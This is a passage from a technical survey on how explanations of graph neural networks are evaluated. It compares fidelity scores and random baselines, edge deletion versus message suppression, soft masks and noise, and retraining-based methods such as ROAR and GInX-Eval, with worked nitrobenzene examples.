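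Removing random edges on BA-2Motifs lowers the probability by a surprisingly large 0.49, probably because random removal often breaks the motif. If an evaluator removes each edge with a probability of 0.3, the chance of breaking a five-edge ring is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. Most random selections therefore have a high Fid+ if the model's prediction depends on every edge of the motif. They are much less likely to score well on Fid-, because the chance that a random 30% of the edges includes the complete ring is only $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%.

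On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer had the best Fid- of all the methods tested but a much lower Fid+ than random edges. The edges it chose were enough to preserve the model's prediction, but the model mostly kept that prediction when they were removed. Reporting only one of the two scores could therefore make PGExplainer look like either the best method or one worse than random selection.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that their scores work, because most explainers beat the random baseline. This inference assumes that the explainers are good. When an explainer scores the same as random edges, we can't tell from the comparison whether the explainer is poor or the score is insensitive.

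A year later, random edges did even better. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, compared seven explainers with random edges and random node features on nine real datasets. Their measure resembles Fid-, but it compares the probabilities of all classes and averages over a set $\mathcal K$ containing the target node $u$ and slightly altered copies of it:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{u' \in \mathcal K}\big\| f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \big\|_2$$

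$G_{u'}$ is the graph around the node or its copy, and $t$ reduces this graph to the parts that the explanation $E_u$ marks as important. A lower score is better. Every method could keep a quarter of the edges or node features. Random edges had the best score on most datasets, and random baselines also matched or beat the explainers at graph classification and predicting missing links.

The individual scores make this slightly less serious. On a graph of credit customers, random edges scored 0.020 and GNNExplainer 0.021, but GraphMASK, which learns to identify edges the model doesn't need, scored 0.012. On a large citation network, random edges and GNNExplainer again scored almost the same, at 0.431 and 0.430, while PGExplainer scored 0.338 and GraphLIME 0.260.

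The explainers that select features also had a harder task than those that select edges. They discard three quarters of the features, while an explanation made of edges keeps all of the target node's own features, which may be enough for the prediction. On the credit graph, random features scored 0.098, about five times worse than random edges. A simple gradient method that selects features scored 0.092, only slightly better than random features, which are the fair comparison for it.

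A newer comparison uses the same explainer on several models. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on eight node-classification datasets. They used gradients to choose the top 10% of edges within two steps of each node, and compared the characterization score of these edges with that of random edges. On a scale where a perfect score is 100, the chosen edges scored an average of 31 points higher than random edges for GFT, a model pretrained on several graphs, and 27 and 24 points higher for the next two models. For the other five, the average difference was 14 points or less. On Citeseer, a citation network, the difference for a GCN was 5.4 points with a standard deviation of 5.7 across five runs, so the gradients may have been no better than chance there.

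## What removing an edge does inside the model

Computing Fid+ and Fid- requires the evaluator to remove edges, which can mean at least two things. Structural deletion takes an edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the edge set, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression leaves the edge in the graph but sets its message to zero. Di Mauro and colleagues show that the choice between them can change which explanation scores better.

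### Deletion and suppression

Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, which are 6, 3 and 0, and gets 3. An explanation marks the edges carrying 6 and 0 as important, so the evaluator removes both. Structural deletion leaves only the message 3, so the average is still 3. Message suppression replaces the two removed messages with zeros, so the node averages 0, 3 and 0 and gets 1. If this average were the model's output, Fid+ would be 0 with deletion and 2 with suppression.

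The two operations also disagree about single edges:

| Message on the removed edge | Output after structural deletion | Output after message suppression |
|---|---:|---:|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 6 and 0 (both edges) | 3 | 1 |

Deleting the edge that carries 3 doesn't change the output, so the edge looks irrelevant, but suppressing it lowers the output by 1. Suppressing the edge that carries 0 has no effect, because its message is already zero, but deleting it raises the output by 1.5, because the node then divides by two instead of three.

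The right operation depends on the question. Deletion shows what the model would output for a graph without the edge. Suppression shows whether the output depends on the message sent along the edge, with the rest of the calculation set up as before. A chemist who wants to know about a molecule without a certain bond needs deletion, while an engineer tracing how information moves through the network probably wants suppression.

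The problem was known by 2020, when Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced GraphMask. They point out that a model trained on graphs where every node has many neighbours may become unstable when a node has few. Many edges may therefore be superfluous except for normalisation. GraphMask keeps such an edge and replaces its message $m$ with a learned vector $b$:

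$$\tilde m = z\,m + (1-z)\,b$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the message is kept and 0 if it is removed. Setting $b=0$ gives message suppression. In the example above, replacing 6 and 0 with $b=3$ would give an average of 3 again, so the result also depends on the replacement value.

Researchers who use standard software may be using suppression without having chosen it. The fidelity function in PyTorch Geometric gives the model the full list of edges and an edge mask instead of rebuilding the graph. The masking code, in Debian's copy of *utils.py*, applies the same mask to every message-passing layer, whereas GraphMask can keep an edge in one layer and drop it in the next.

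### When the two operations agree

Di Mauro and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee the same output. First, the aggregation must *absorb zero*, meaning that an extra zero message never changes the result. A sum meets this condition, but an average doesn't, because the zero counts as one of the messages. Second, the coefficients must be *edge-set free*, meaning that removing edges never changes the coefficients on the others. A GIN meets this condition because its coefficients are always 1. Degree normalisation and attention don't, as we saw for the nitrogen in nitrobenzene.

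If every layer meets both conditions, and the readout uses only the final node vectors, deletion and suppression give the same output for any graph, any model weights and any set of removed edges. The proof goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Neither operation touches the node features, so every node starts with the same vector in both cases.
2. Suppose the vectors still match after some number of layers. Each surviving edge then carries the same message in both cases.
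3. Deletion recomputes the coefficients on these messages, but they come out unchanged because they are edge-set free.
4. Suppression adds some zeros to the same collection of messages, and the aggregation absorbs them.
5. Every node therefore computes the same new vector, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. An average whose coefficients equal the number of neighbours breaks both, but it is equivalent to a sum, so deletion and suppression still agree. The proof also assumes that the evaluator keeps every node. If the evaluator discarded a hydrogen isolated by deleting its bond to carbon, even a GIN could give different outputs for the two operations.

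For models that sum their messages, there is an exact formula for the difference at the first layer. Let $E$ be the original edges, $U$ the removed ones, $c_{uv}$ the coefficient on the message from $u$ to $v$, and $\psi$ the message itself. The sum at node $v$ after deletion exceeds the sum after suppression by

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi(x_u,x_v)$$

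The removed edges contribute nothing to either sum, so the whole gap comes from edges that the evaluator did not remove. In nitrobenzene, suppose every message in a GCN's first layer equals 1. The nitrogen's sum is about 1.21 in the intact molecule. Suppressing one oxygen's message lowers it to 0.85. Deleting the bond instead raises the remaining coefficients, so the sum falls only to 1.03 and the bond looks about half as important.

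To see how large the gap could be at the output, Di Mauro and colleagues took untrained models and tried every possible set of removed edges in a small irregular graph. The models included GATv2, a later version of the graph attention network, and GraphSAGE, a design that can use either a sum or an average:

| Model | Absorbs zero | Edge-set free | Largest gap in a logit |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
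| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with an average | no | yes | 0.410 |

The two versions of GraphSAGE had identical weights, so the gap between them comes entirely from the aggregation. But these results are worst cases for random weights, and they don't indicate how large the gap is in a trained model. A bigger change in the coefficients doesn't guarantee a bigger gap, because if two coefficients each rise by 2 and their messages are 1 and −1, the changes cancel.

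### Building a ranking one way and testing it another

Many explainers also weaken or remove edges while they search for an explanation, so the choice between deletion and suppression arises in both the search and the evaluation. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether a ranking of edges scores better when the evaluator uses the same operation as the explainer.

They ranked edges with integrated gradients, a method that puts a gate on each edge, gradually opens all the gates from 0 to 1, and adds up each gate's effect on the output along the way. In the structural version, the gate acts before the model computes its degree normalisation or attention weights, so a half-open gate also changes the coefficients of other edges. In the message version, the gate multiplies only the finished message. They then removed the top 10% of edges in each ranking, the top 20%, and so on up to half, and plotted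 how far the logit of the originally predicted class fell. The score is the area under this curve, so a bigger fall gives a higher score. They scored both rankings with both operations.

Di Mauro and colleagues ran the experiment on nine graph-classification datasets, with a GIN and a GCN for each and a GATv2 for four of them. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 40 models, from ten random seeds at each of four depths, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. The nine GIN combinations served as a control because, in theory, deletion and suppression should agree exactly for them. The outputs agreed to within $10^{-5}$, which is rounding error. They excluded the GCN and GATv2 for Tox21, a toxicity dataset, because those models had learned very little, which left eleven combinations in which the two operations could differ.

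In nine of the eleven, each ranking beat the other under its own operation. These are some of the results, including both exceptions:

| Dataset and model | Lead of the structural ranking under deletion | Lead of the message ranking under suppression |
|---|---:|---:|
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 |
| BACE (enzyme inhibitors), GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| BA-MultiShapes (planted motifs), GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
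| Synth-Dist (distance between two houses), GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

These differences are fairly large. The curve covers only half the range of removals, so a lead of 0.438 in area means the logit fell by an extra 0.88 on average. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, lowering the larger logit by that much would reduce that class's probability from 0.88 to about 0.75.

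Di Mauro and colleagues also add the two leads together and call the sum the interaction. A positive interaction means that the structural ranking does better, relative to the message ranking, under deletion than under suppression. The interaction was positive in ten of the eleven combinations, including Synth-Dist, where the message ranking scored higher under both operations but by much less under deletion. The exception, BA-2Motifs, had no clear positive interaction, and its estimate changed from +0.43 for two-layer models to −0.92 for four-layer models.

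Han and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary neural networks. A benchmark that uses only suppression would probably favour explainers built on suppression, even if another explainer better predicted what happens when an edge is actually absent. The ranking with the larger area is not necessarily the better explanation, and Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that it is.

The evidence for GNNExplainer is weaker. PyTorch Geometric's version multiplies each message by the mask after normalisation, so it works by suppression. When Di Mauro and colleagues scored the same GNNExplainer rankings with both suppression and deletion, the scores clearly differed in seven of the eleven combinations. Suppression gave the higher score in five and deletion in two. They also built a structural version of GNNExplainer, but each version did better under its own operation in only four combinations.

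GNNExplainer's instability makes these results hard to interpret. Restarting it on the same graph often produced quite different rankings, and the rankings remained unstable even after 1,600 optimisation steps. *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) reports a similar problem with GNNExplainer's scores for node features. The paper's models classified random graphs perfectly, but the features that GNNExplainer marked as important varied substantially with the random seed, the architecture and the settings.

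The experiment is also limited to graph classification. The three usable GATv2 models were all for molecules, so the results can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of the data. The datasets are not a random sample, so the nine out of eleven result can't be used to estimate how often the effect would occur elsewhere.

### One edge or two arcs

A graph neural network treats an undirected edge as two arcs, one for each direction, so the 14 bonds of nitrobenzene become 28 arcs. Removing the top 10%, rounded up, removes three arcs, which could each belong to a different bond. Information could still flow the other way along all three bonds.

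The main results above are for separate arcs. When Di Mauro and colleagues summed the scores of each pair of arcs and removed both together, each ranking did better under its own operation in all eleven combinations. BA-2Motifs with a GCN, which had shown no clear interaction with separate arcs, showed a positive interaction of 0.332 with pairs.

Ranking arcs makes sense for studying how information flows, because the message from an oxygen to the nitrogen may matter even if the message back doesn't. But no molecule has a bond in only one direction, so a chemist would learn more from a test that removes whole bonds.

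The measured effect of removing an edge also depends on which output is used. If the removal lowers both logits in a two-class model by 1, from 2 and 0 to 1 and −1, the softmax probabilities don't change. An evaluator would then call the edge important based on the predicted class's logit but irrelevant based on its probability.

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated their analysis with the probability and with the margin, which in a two-class model is the difference between the logits. Each ranking did better under its own operation in nine combinations with the probability and eight with the margin, so the overall finding doesn't depend on using logits, though individual results can. For example, suppression gave GNNExplainer's rankings on BA-2Motifs with a GCN a higher score than deletion when they measured the logit, but a lower one when they measured the probability.

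### Masks between 0 and 1

The soft masks that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn don't correspond to any real molecule, since a bond can't be half present. The effect of a weight such as 0.5 also depends on where it enters the calculation. In the example with messages of 6, 3 and 0, a weight of 0.5 on the first edge reduces its message to 3, so the messages add up to 6. If the weight applies only to the message, the node divides this total by 3 and gets 2. If the edge also counts as half a neighbour, the node divides by 2.5 and gets 2.4.

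*RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for explaining predictions of missing facts in knowledge graphs, makes the structural choice. When a model averages its messages, the method adjusts the denominator to reflect the neighbours that still have significant weight. This sort of adjustment can make small weights misleading. If all three edges in the example had a weight of 0.01 and the denominator shrank in proportion, the average would still be exactly 3. The mask would seem to have removed nearly everything, but the node's output would be unchanged.

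Small weights are also a problem for message masks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that any nonzero weight can let information through, and later layers may amplify a weak message. GraphMask therefore uses gates that can reach exactly zero during training.

Turning a mask's weights into yes-or-no decisions about edges changes what the evaluator tests. Suppose a model predicts "mutagenic" whenever the messages reaching a node add up to at least 1, and two edges each carry a message of 1. A mask that gives both edges a weight of 0.5 preserves the prediction, because the weighted messages still add up to 1. If the evaluator then keeps only edges with weights above 0.5, both disappear and the prediction changes. A slightly lower threshold keeps both, although either edge alone would preserve the prediction.

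Software defaults can also matter. In Debian's copy of PyTorch Geometric's *explanation.py*, the function that extracts an explanation subgraph keeps every edge with a weight above zero. A sigmoid never returns exactly zero, so unless another step sets low weights to zero, the "subgraph" would be the whole graph.

Evaluators could avoid thresholds by scoring the soft mask directly, using one minus each weight as the complement. But a mask with 0.5 everywhere is its own complement. Keeping the explanation and removing it would be the same operation, so Fid+ and Fid- would be equal.

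Some recent explainers apply the threshold during the search instead of afterwards. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) runs the model on a graph containing only the edges with weights above 0.5. A hard threshold's gradient is zero almost everywhere, which would prevent the weights from being learned, so the method calculates gradients as if the threshold weren't there. According to the paper, this introduces a bias, and the convergence proofs cover only the version with soft weights. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses the same technique to search for edges to add as well as remove.

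A more direct solution is to use soft weights only to order the edges. In *RACE*, Yao and Zhao (2026) look for small sets of edges whose removal changes a node's predicted class. For their edge-level explanations, they learn a soft mask, delete edges in batches in the order it gives, and run the model on the binary mask after each batch. They then restore any edges that didn't need to be deleted. They have therefore observed every class change they report.

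But Yao and Zhao use "deletion" to mean message suppression. They set messages to zero, keep the attention weights from the intact graph, and count the two directions of an edge separately. Removing the same edges from the data and rerunning the model might not change its prediction.

Optimising a mask for a single input can miss edges the model uses, even when the mask is hard. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a task in which a model had to decide whether a graph had more edges of one colour than another. The model needed to count the edges of both colours, but a search for the smallest sufficient subgraph could keep one edge of the majority colour and delete the rest, since one is more than zero. An exhaustive search of this kind found only 16.7% of the relevant edges, and GNNExplainer found 16.8%. GraphMask found all of them when it learned one rule for many graphs, but only 26.2% when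 it was optimised for each graph separately.

### Replacing messages with noise

Another option is to corrupt a message without making it smaller. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, argue that masking confuses two effects, because it removes the information in a message and also reduces the total size of the messages in a layer. If $\rho_e$ is the weight on edge $e$, and $\eta_e$ is that edge's share of the layer's total squared message length, masking multiplies the total by

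$$1-\sum_e(1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

A weight of 0.5 on every edge, for example, leaves a quarter of the total. Luo, Yin and colleagues call this shrinkage scale drift and argue that it builds up over layers. Their proof analyzes each layer with its original inputs, so it doesn't show how the effects combine in a running network. Their measurements are more direct evidence. In GCNs and GINs, masking shrank the first layer's messages, and the gap persisted or grew in later layers.

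Their alternative mixes each message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

$$\tilde m=\sqrt{\rho}\,m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

At $\rho=1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho=0$ it has its original length but a random direction. The random vector is equally likely to point either way along any line, so the cross term in the squared length averages to zero. The expected squared length is therefore $\rho\|m\|^2+(1-\rho)\|m\|^2=\|m\|^2$. NICE searches for a small set of messages that bring back the original prediction when restored from noise, then scores each edge by how much it contributes to that recovery.

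Replacing each message with random noise of the same length doesn't preserve the length of the sum. If four neighbours send identical messages of length 1, the sum has length 4. Four independent random vectors of length 1 partly cancel, so their sum typically has a length of about 2. The noise also preserves any information in a message's length, which is a drawback if the model uses that information.

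NICE agreed with annotated substructures better on average than nine other methods across eight molecular tasks, which is evidence of plausibility. Luo, Yin and colleagues also compared noise with masking directly on two ring-detection tasks. They kept either the annotated edges or a random selection of the same size, perturbed the rest, and measured how much support for the original prediction fell, on a normalised scale:

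| Task | Edges kept | Fall with masking | Fall with noise |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| More than four rings | annotated | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| More than four rings | random | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| A ring of more than six atoms | annotated | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| A ring of more than six atoms | random | 0.48 | 0.13 |

They interpret the smaller falls as evidence that noise disturbs the model less. That seems right, but noise caused almost the same fall for random edges as for annotated ones. If the model relies on the annotated rings, a test of sufficiency should distinguish the two. Masking distinguished them somewhat on the second task and hardly at all on the first.

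Noise also tests something different from deletion. The main NICE experiments used GINs, for which zeroing a message has exactly the same effect as deleting the edge. The loss of scale is therefore part of the effect of a missing bond, and a GIN may well use it, since summing messages allows it to count neighbours. Luo, Yin and colleagues say they don't regard noise as a smoother version of deletion.

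### Models with removable terms

If a model's output is a sum of separate contributions, an evaluator can remove one by subtracting it. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models*, built such a model for hypergraphs, in which a single hyperedge can join any number of nodes. One of their tasks was to find missing reactions in models of bacterial metabolism. The nodes are chemicals, and each reaction is a hyperedge that joins all the chemicals involved. In its simplest form, the score for a candidate reaction $e_i$ is

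$$z_i=\sum_j \kappa(e_i,e_j)\,\phi(e_j)$$

where $\phi(e_j)$ depends only on the chemical features of reaction $e_j$, and $\kappa(e_i,e_j)$ depends on how far apart the two reactions are in the hypergraph. Feng, Zheng and colleagues can therefore drop the term for one reaction without renormalising the others, and the score changes by exactly the amount of that term.

For each candidate, they removed the ten largest terms other than the candidate's own. On two of the four metabolic networks, this lowered the area under the ROC curve by 4.7 and 5.0 percentage points, while removing ten random terms lowered it by at most 0.02. On the other two networks, removing the largest terms lowered the area by only 0.5 and 0.6 points, partly because those models relied less on other reactions.

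Deleting a reaction from the hypergraph can change the weights of the other reactions, which dropping its term does not. The weight $\kappa$ is calculated by dividing by the number of reactions at the same distance from $e_i$. If there are four, each gets a quarter of the weight for that distance. Dropping one term leaves the other three with a quarter each, but deleting the reaction and recomputing would give them a third each. Deletion might also change some distances, if the shortest path between two other reactions went through the deleted one. Subtracting the term gives the exact effect of suppressing the message, but measuring the effect of structural deletion would require running the model again.

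Feng, Zheng and colleagues' version for classifying nodes instead gives each neighbour a learned weight. After removing a neighbour, they renormalise the remaining weights, which is closer to structural deletion. On a dataset of 3D objects, removing the neighbour with the largest weight lowered the predicted probability by 0.0048, 12.2 times as much as removing a random one (0.0004). Even the most important neighbour therefore had very little effect on the prediction.

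## When the altered graph is unlike anything the model has seen

Fidelity scores can be hard to interpret even when everyone agrees on how to remove an edge. To calculate Fid- for a nitro group, an evaluator may give the model only two bonds, although the model was trained on whole molecules. This fragment is out of distribution, or unlike the training data, so the model's output for it may mean little. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* uses this example to argue that Fid+ and Fid- are unreliable. A changed output could mean that the model needed the missing evidence, or only that it handles fragments poorly.

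### Lost evidence or a strange input

The same problem had already come up with images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, so random pixels would have counted as an excellent explanation if judged by the fall in accuracy alone. The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

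Fang, Liu and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* that this problem is worse for graphs. A pixel can change slightly, but deleting even one edge can produce a graph that breaks the rules of its domain. For example, deleting one ring bond from nitrobenzene leaves two carbons with too few bonds. Keeping only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds isolates the other 11 atoms, unless the evaluator discards them too.

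An unfamiliar input can also make a bad explanation look good. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a model correctly classifies a molecule as mutagenic because it contains an amino group, but an explanation marks a harmless carbon–chlorine bond instead. The model still predicts "mutagenic" when given only that bond, so the wrong explanation gets a good Fid-.

*GInX-Eval* looks for this problem in a GIN trained on MUTAG by comparing the model's vectors, taken just after the readout, for whole molecules and for explanation subgraphs. It projects these vectors into two dimensions with t-SNE and UMAP. In both projections, the explanations of toxic molecules lie closer to the non-toxic molecules, and the model classifies these fragments as non-toxic even though chemists regard them as the toxic parts.

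This shows that the model treats the fragments differently from the molecules they came from, but it doesn't show why. Two models could both give an isolated nitro group a probability of 0.1 for different reasons. One needs a ring as well as a nitro group, so its low output correctly indicates that the explanation is incomplete. The other uses only the nitro group but gives arbitrary outputs for very small graphs. An evaluator couldn't tell the two models apart by running them on that fragment, because their outputs would be the same.

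Other inputs might distinguish the two models. For example, an evaluator could attach the nitro group to a chain of carbons, which makes a complete molecule without a ring. The first model should still give a low probability and the second a high one, provided the training data included molecules of this kind. Comparing the explanation with random edges, as in the previous tests, is a weaker control. It accounts for the number of missing edges, but a graph missing three scattered edges and a graph missing one functional group can differ from the training data in different ways.

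### Removing a random share of the edges

One repair is to change less of the graph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* proposes robust fidelity, which removes a random part of the explanation, or a random part of the complement, and averages over many draws:

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y-f\big(G\setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)_y\big]$$

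$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(G)_y-f\big(S\cup E_{\alpha_2}(G\setminus S)\big)_y\big]$$

Here $E_\alpha$ picks each edge independently with probability $\alpha$, so $\alpha_1$ is the share of the explanation that the evaluator removes, and $\alpha_2$ is the share of the complement that the evaluator keeps. The class whose probability the evaluator tracks is $y$.

With $\alpha_1=1$, the whole explanation is removed and the first formula becomes the ordinary Fid+. With $\alpha_2=0$, only the explanation remains and the second formula becomes the ordinary Fid-. Setting $\alpha_1=0$ and $\alpha_2=1$ leaves the graph untouched, so the input is normal but every explanation scores zero on both measures. The paper mostly uses $\alpha_1=0.1$ and $\alpha_2=0.9$.

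Suppose an explanation of nitrobenzene consists of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, and the model's probability is 0.9 for the intact molecule, 0.6 with one of these bonds missing, and 0.2 with both missing:

| $\alpha_1$ | Chance of removing neither | Chance of removing one | Chance of removing both | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
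| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

At the paper's usual setting, four out of five draws leave the molecule unchanged, and the score mostly reflects what happens when a single bond is missing.

Mild removal doesn't always produce a normal graph either. When the evaluator keeps each of the other 12 bonds with probability 0.9, at least one of the six ring bonds is lost in $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%, of the draws, which breaks the ring. The paper reports that its mildly altered graphs look in distribution, but that result comes from BA-2Motifs, where no chemical rules apply. Its similarity measure also uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph and reconstructs it, rather than the model under test.

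To test the score, the researchers made explanations whose quality they knew. They started from the true motif, deleted a share of its edges at random, and added a random share of the edges outside it. They then checked whether the scores ranked these candidates by edit distance, which is the number of edges by which a candidate differs from the motif. A good Fid+ should fall as this distance grows, giving a rank correlation of −1:

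| Dataset | GCN, Fid+ | GCN, robust Fid+ | GIN, Fid+ | GIN, robust Fid+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG (4,337 molecules) | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For the GCN on MUTAG, the ordinary score barely correlates with the distance, while the robust score ranks the candidates perfectly. But these correlations compare average scores at six levels of damage to the motif, so they don't show how reliable the score is for one explanation of one molecule.

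The test also seems to favour the new score, because random edge edits produced both the candidates and the scores. When $\alpha_1$ is small, few draws remove more than one edge, so

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+}\approx\alpha_1\sum_{e\in S}\big(f(G)_y-f(G\setminus e)_y\big)$$

For the nitrobenzene explanation this gives $0.1\times(0.3+0.3)=0.06$, almost exactly the value in the table. Each motif edge in a candidate adds its own effect to the sum. If deleting a motif edge usually lowers the probability, then removing motif edges from a candidate almost has to lower its score. A near-perfect correlation therefore shows that single motif edges matter to the model, but it doesn't show much about whether the score could rank the errors of real explainers, which might miss a whole connected part or consistently pick the wrong one.

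This approximation may also help explain the reversed sign for the GIN on Tree-Grid, where deleting grid edges apparently tended to raise the probability. The paper suggests that the GIN generalises poorly on this dataset because GINs were designed for graph classification, but the GIN's test accuracy was 0.97, higher than the GCN's 0.94. Perhaps the GIN doesn't use the grid as the dataset's builders expected, in which case the scores could be right and the motif would be the wrong standard for judging them.

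The choice of $\alpha_1$ matters a lot. With a GCN on Tree-Cycles, the correlation became positive once $\alpha_1$ rose above 0.2, so a slightly stronger removal would have ranked the candidates backwards. The researchers could see this because they knew the motif. On a real dataset without annotated answers, an evaluator would have no obvious way to choose $\alpha_1$.

Mild removal is also less sensitive to duplicate evidence. In the earlier model where either of two nitro groups is enough, the explanation containing both had a Fid+ of 0.8. Suppose this explanation has one edge from each group, and that removing the edge disables the group. With $\alpha_1=0.1$, both edges disappear in only 1% of draws, so the score falls to 0.008.

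In a case study on MUTAG, the ordinary Fid-, for which lower is better, was 0.627 for the true explanation and −0.030 for a wrong one that differed by ten edges, so the wrong one scored much better. On the robust Fid-, the true explanation scored better, but only slightly (0.303 against 0.352). Even with the true explanation intact, removing about a tenth of the other edges lowered the probability by 0.303. Either the model used some of those edges, or it is sensitive to mild damage as well.

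The extra computing time is moderate. With 50 draws per graph, the calculation for the GCN took 302 seconds instead of 57 on MUTAG, and 64 seconds instead of 4 on Tree-Grid. The average score hardly changed between 10 and 100 draws, so fewer than 50 would probably be enough.

### Training the model on altered graphs

Another fix is to train a model on the altered graphs, so that they resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues did this for images with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed an explainer's highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy meant a better explainer.

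*GInX-Eval* adapts this to graphs, but it continues training the existing model instead of starting again:

1. The explainer ranks the edges of every graph in the dataset.
2. The evaluator deletes the top 10% of edges from all the training and test graphs.
3. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on the altered training graphs and measures its accuracy on the altered test graphs.
4. The evaluator repeats this for the top 20%, the top 30% and so on, starting from the full graphs each time.

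The GInX score at each level is one minus the test accuracy. A second score, EdgeRank, adds up the increases in the GInX score from one level to the next and gives early increases more weight. Explainers that rank the most informative edges first therefore get a higher EdgeRank score.

The paper checks the procedure on BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either houses or grids. When the evaluator deleted the edges outside these motifs first, the original model's accuracy fell even though the motifs were still there. The fine-tuned model's accuracy didn't fall. When the evaluator deleted the motif edges first, accuracy dropped sharply even with fine-tuning. The result from deleting the outside edges first is better evidence of a distribution problem than the pictures of the model's internal vectors, because it shows that the remaining edges were still enough to classify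 the graphs.

The procedure needs up to ten rounds of fine-tuning for each explainer. The slowest combination in the paper, a GAT on graphs made from images of handwritten digits, took 291 seconds per round, so ten rounds for each of five random seeds would take about four hours. The paper presents *GInX-Eval* as a way to validate other metrics, not as a score for routine use.

The way the evaluator removes edges still matters during fine-tuning. Setting edge weights to zero lowered accuracy by only about 0.01, whereas deleting the edges lowered it by about 0.1. The paper describes one of the architectures as adding a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's vector. A weight of zero therefore leaves that vector in the message, and the model can keep learning from it.

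A more basic objection is that retraining produces a different model from the one the explainer explained. Suppose a model relies entirely on nitro group A, although group B predicts the label equally well. An explanation that marks A is completely faithful. But if the evaluator removes A from every graph and fine-tunes the model, the model can learn to use B instead. Accuracy then stays the same, which makes the explanation look worthless.

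Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. They also recommend testing with different fractions of the inputs removed, because accuracy should drop suddenly once all the redundant inputs are gone. This would show that A and B are redundant, but not that the original model used only A. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, describes ROAR as more of a test of whether an explainer finds the key features of the *dataset*.

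The demonstration that Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining illustrates the objection. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the other 12 first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a terrible ranking. In their formula, however, all 16 features share a noise term, and a least-squares model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to cancel that noise in the other four. If the original model did this, it depended on the features they removed. Retraining produced a different model that could predict the label without them.

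Removing edges according to an explanation can also reveal the class. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *F-Fidelity*, and earlier researchers had found it in ROAR. Suppose an explainer marks the nitro group in every mutagenic molecule and a carbon–hydrogen bond in every harmless one. After the evaluator removes the marked parts, a retrained model can recognise the class from which part is missing. Accuracy then stays high, so a good explainer gets a bad score.

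Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that the score can also improve when an explanation becomes less informative about the model. They blurred the importance maps of several explainers without using the model or the image. This can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They attribute this to the shape of the removed area. With half of each bird photograph missing, retrained networks were right 71% of the time if the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% if they formed one rectangle. Song and colleagues tested only images, but a similar bias might favour connected subgraphs over scattered edges, since a gap in one place is harder to fill in from the surroundings.

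F-Fidelity tries to avoid the leak by training on random removals instead of the explainer's choices. The evaluator fine-tunes one copy of the model on inputs with up to a share $\beta$ of their elements missing, and uses this copy to test every explainer. During the test, the evaluator removes a random share $\alpha$ of the explanation, as in robust fidelity, but never more than the copy saw in training. For an input with $n$ elements and an explanation with $s$, the share actually removed is

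$$\alpha^+=\min\Big(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Big)$$

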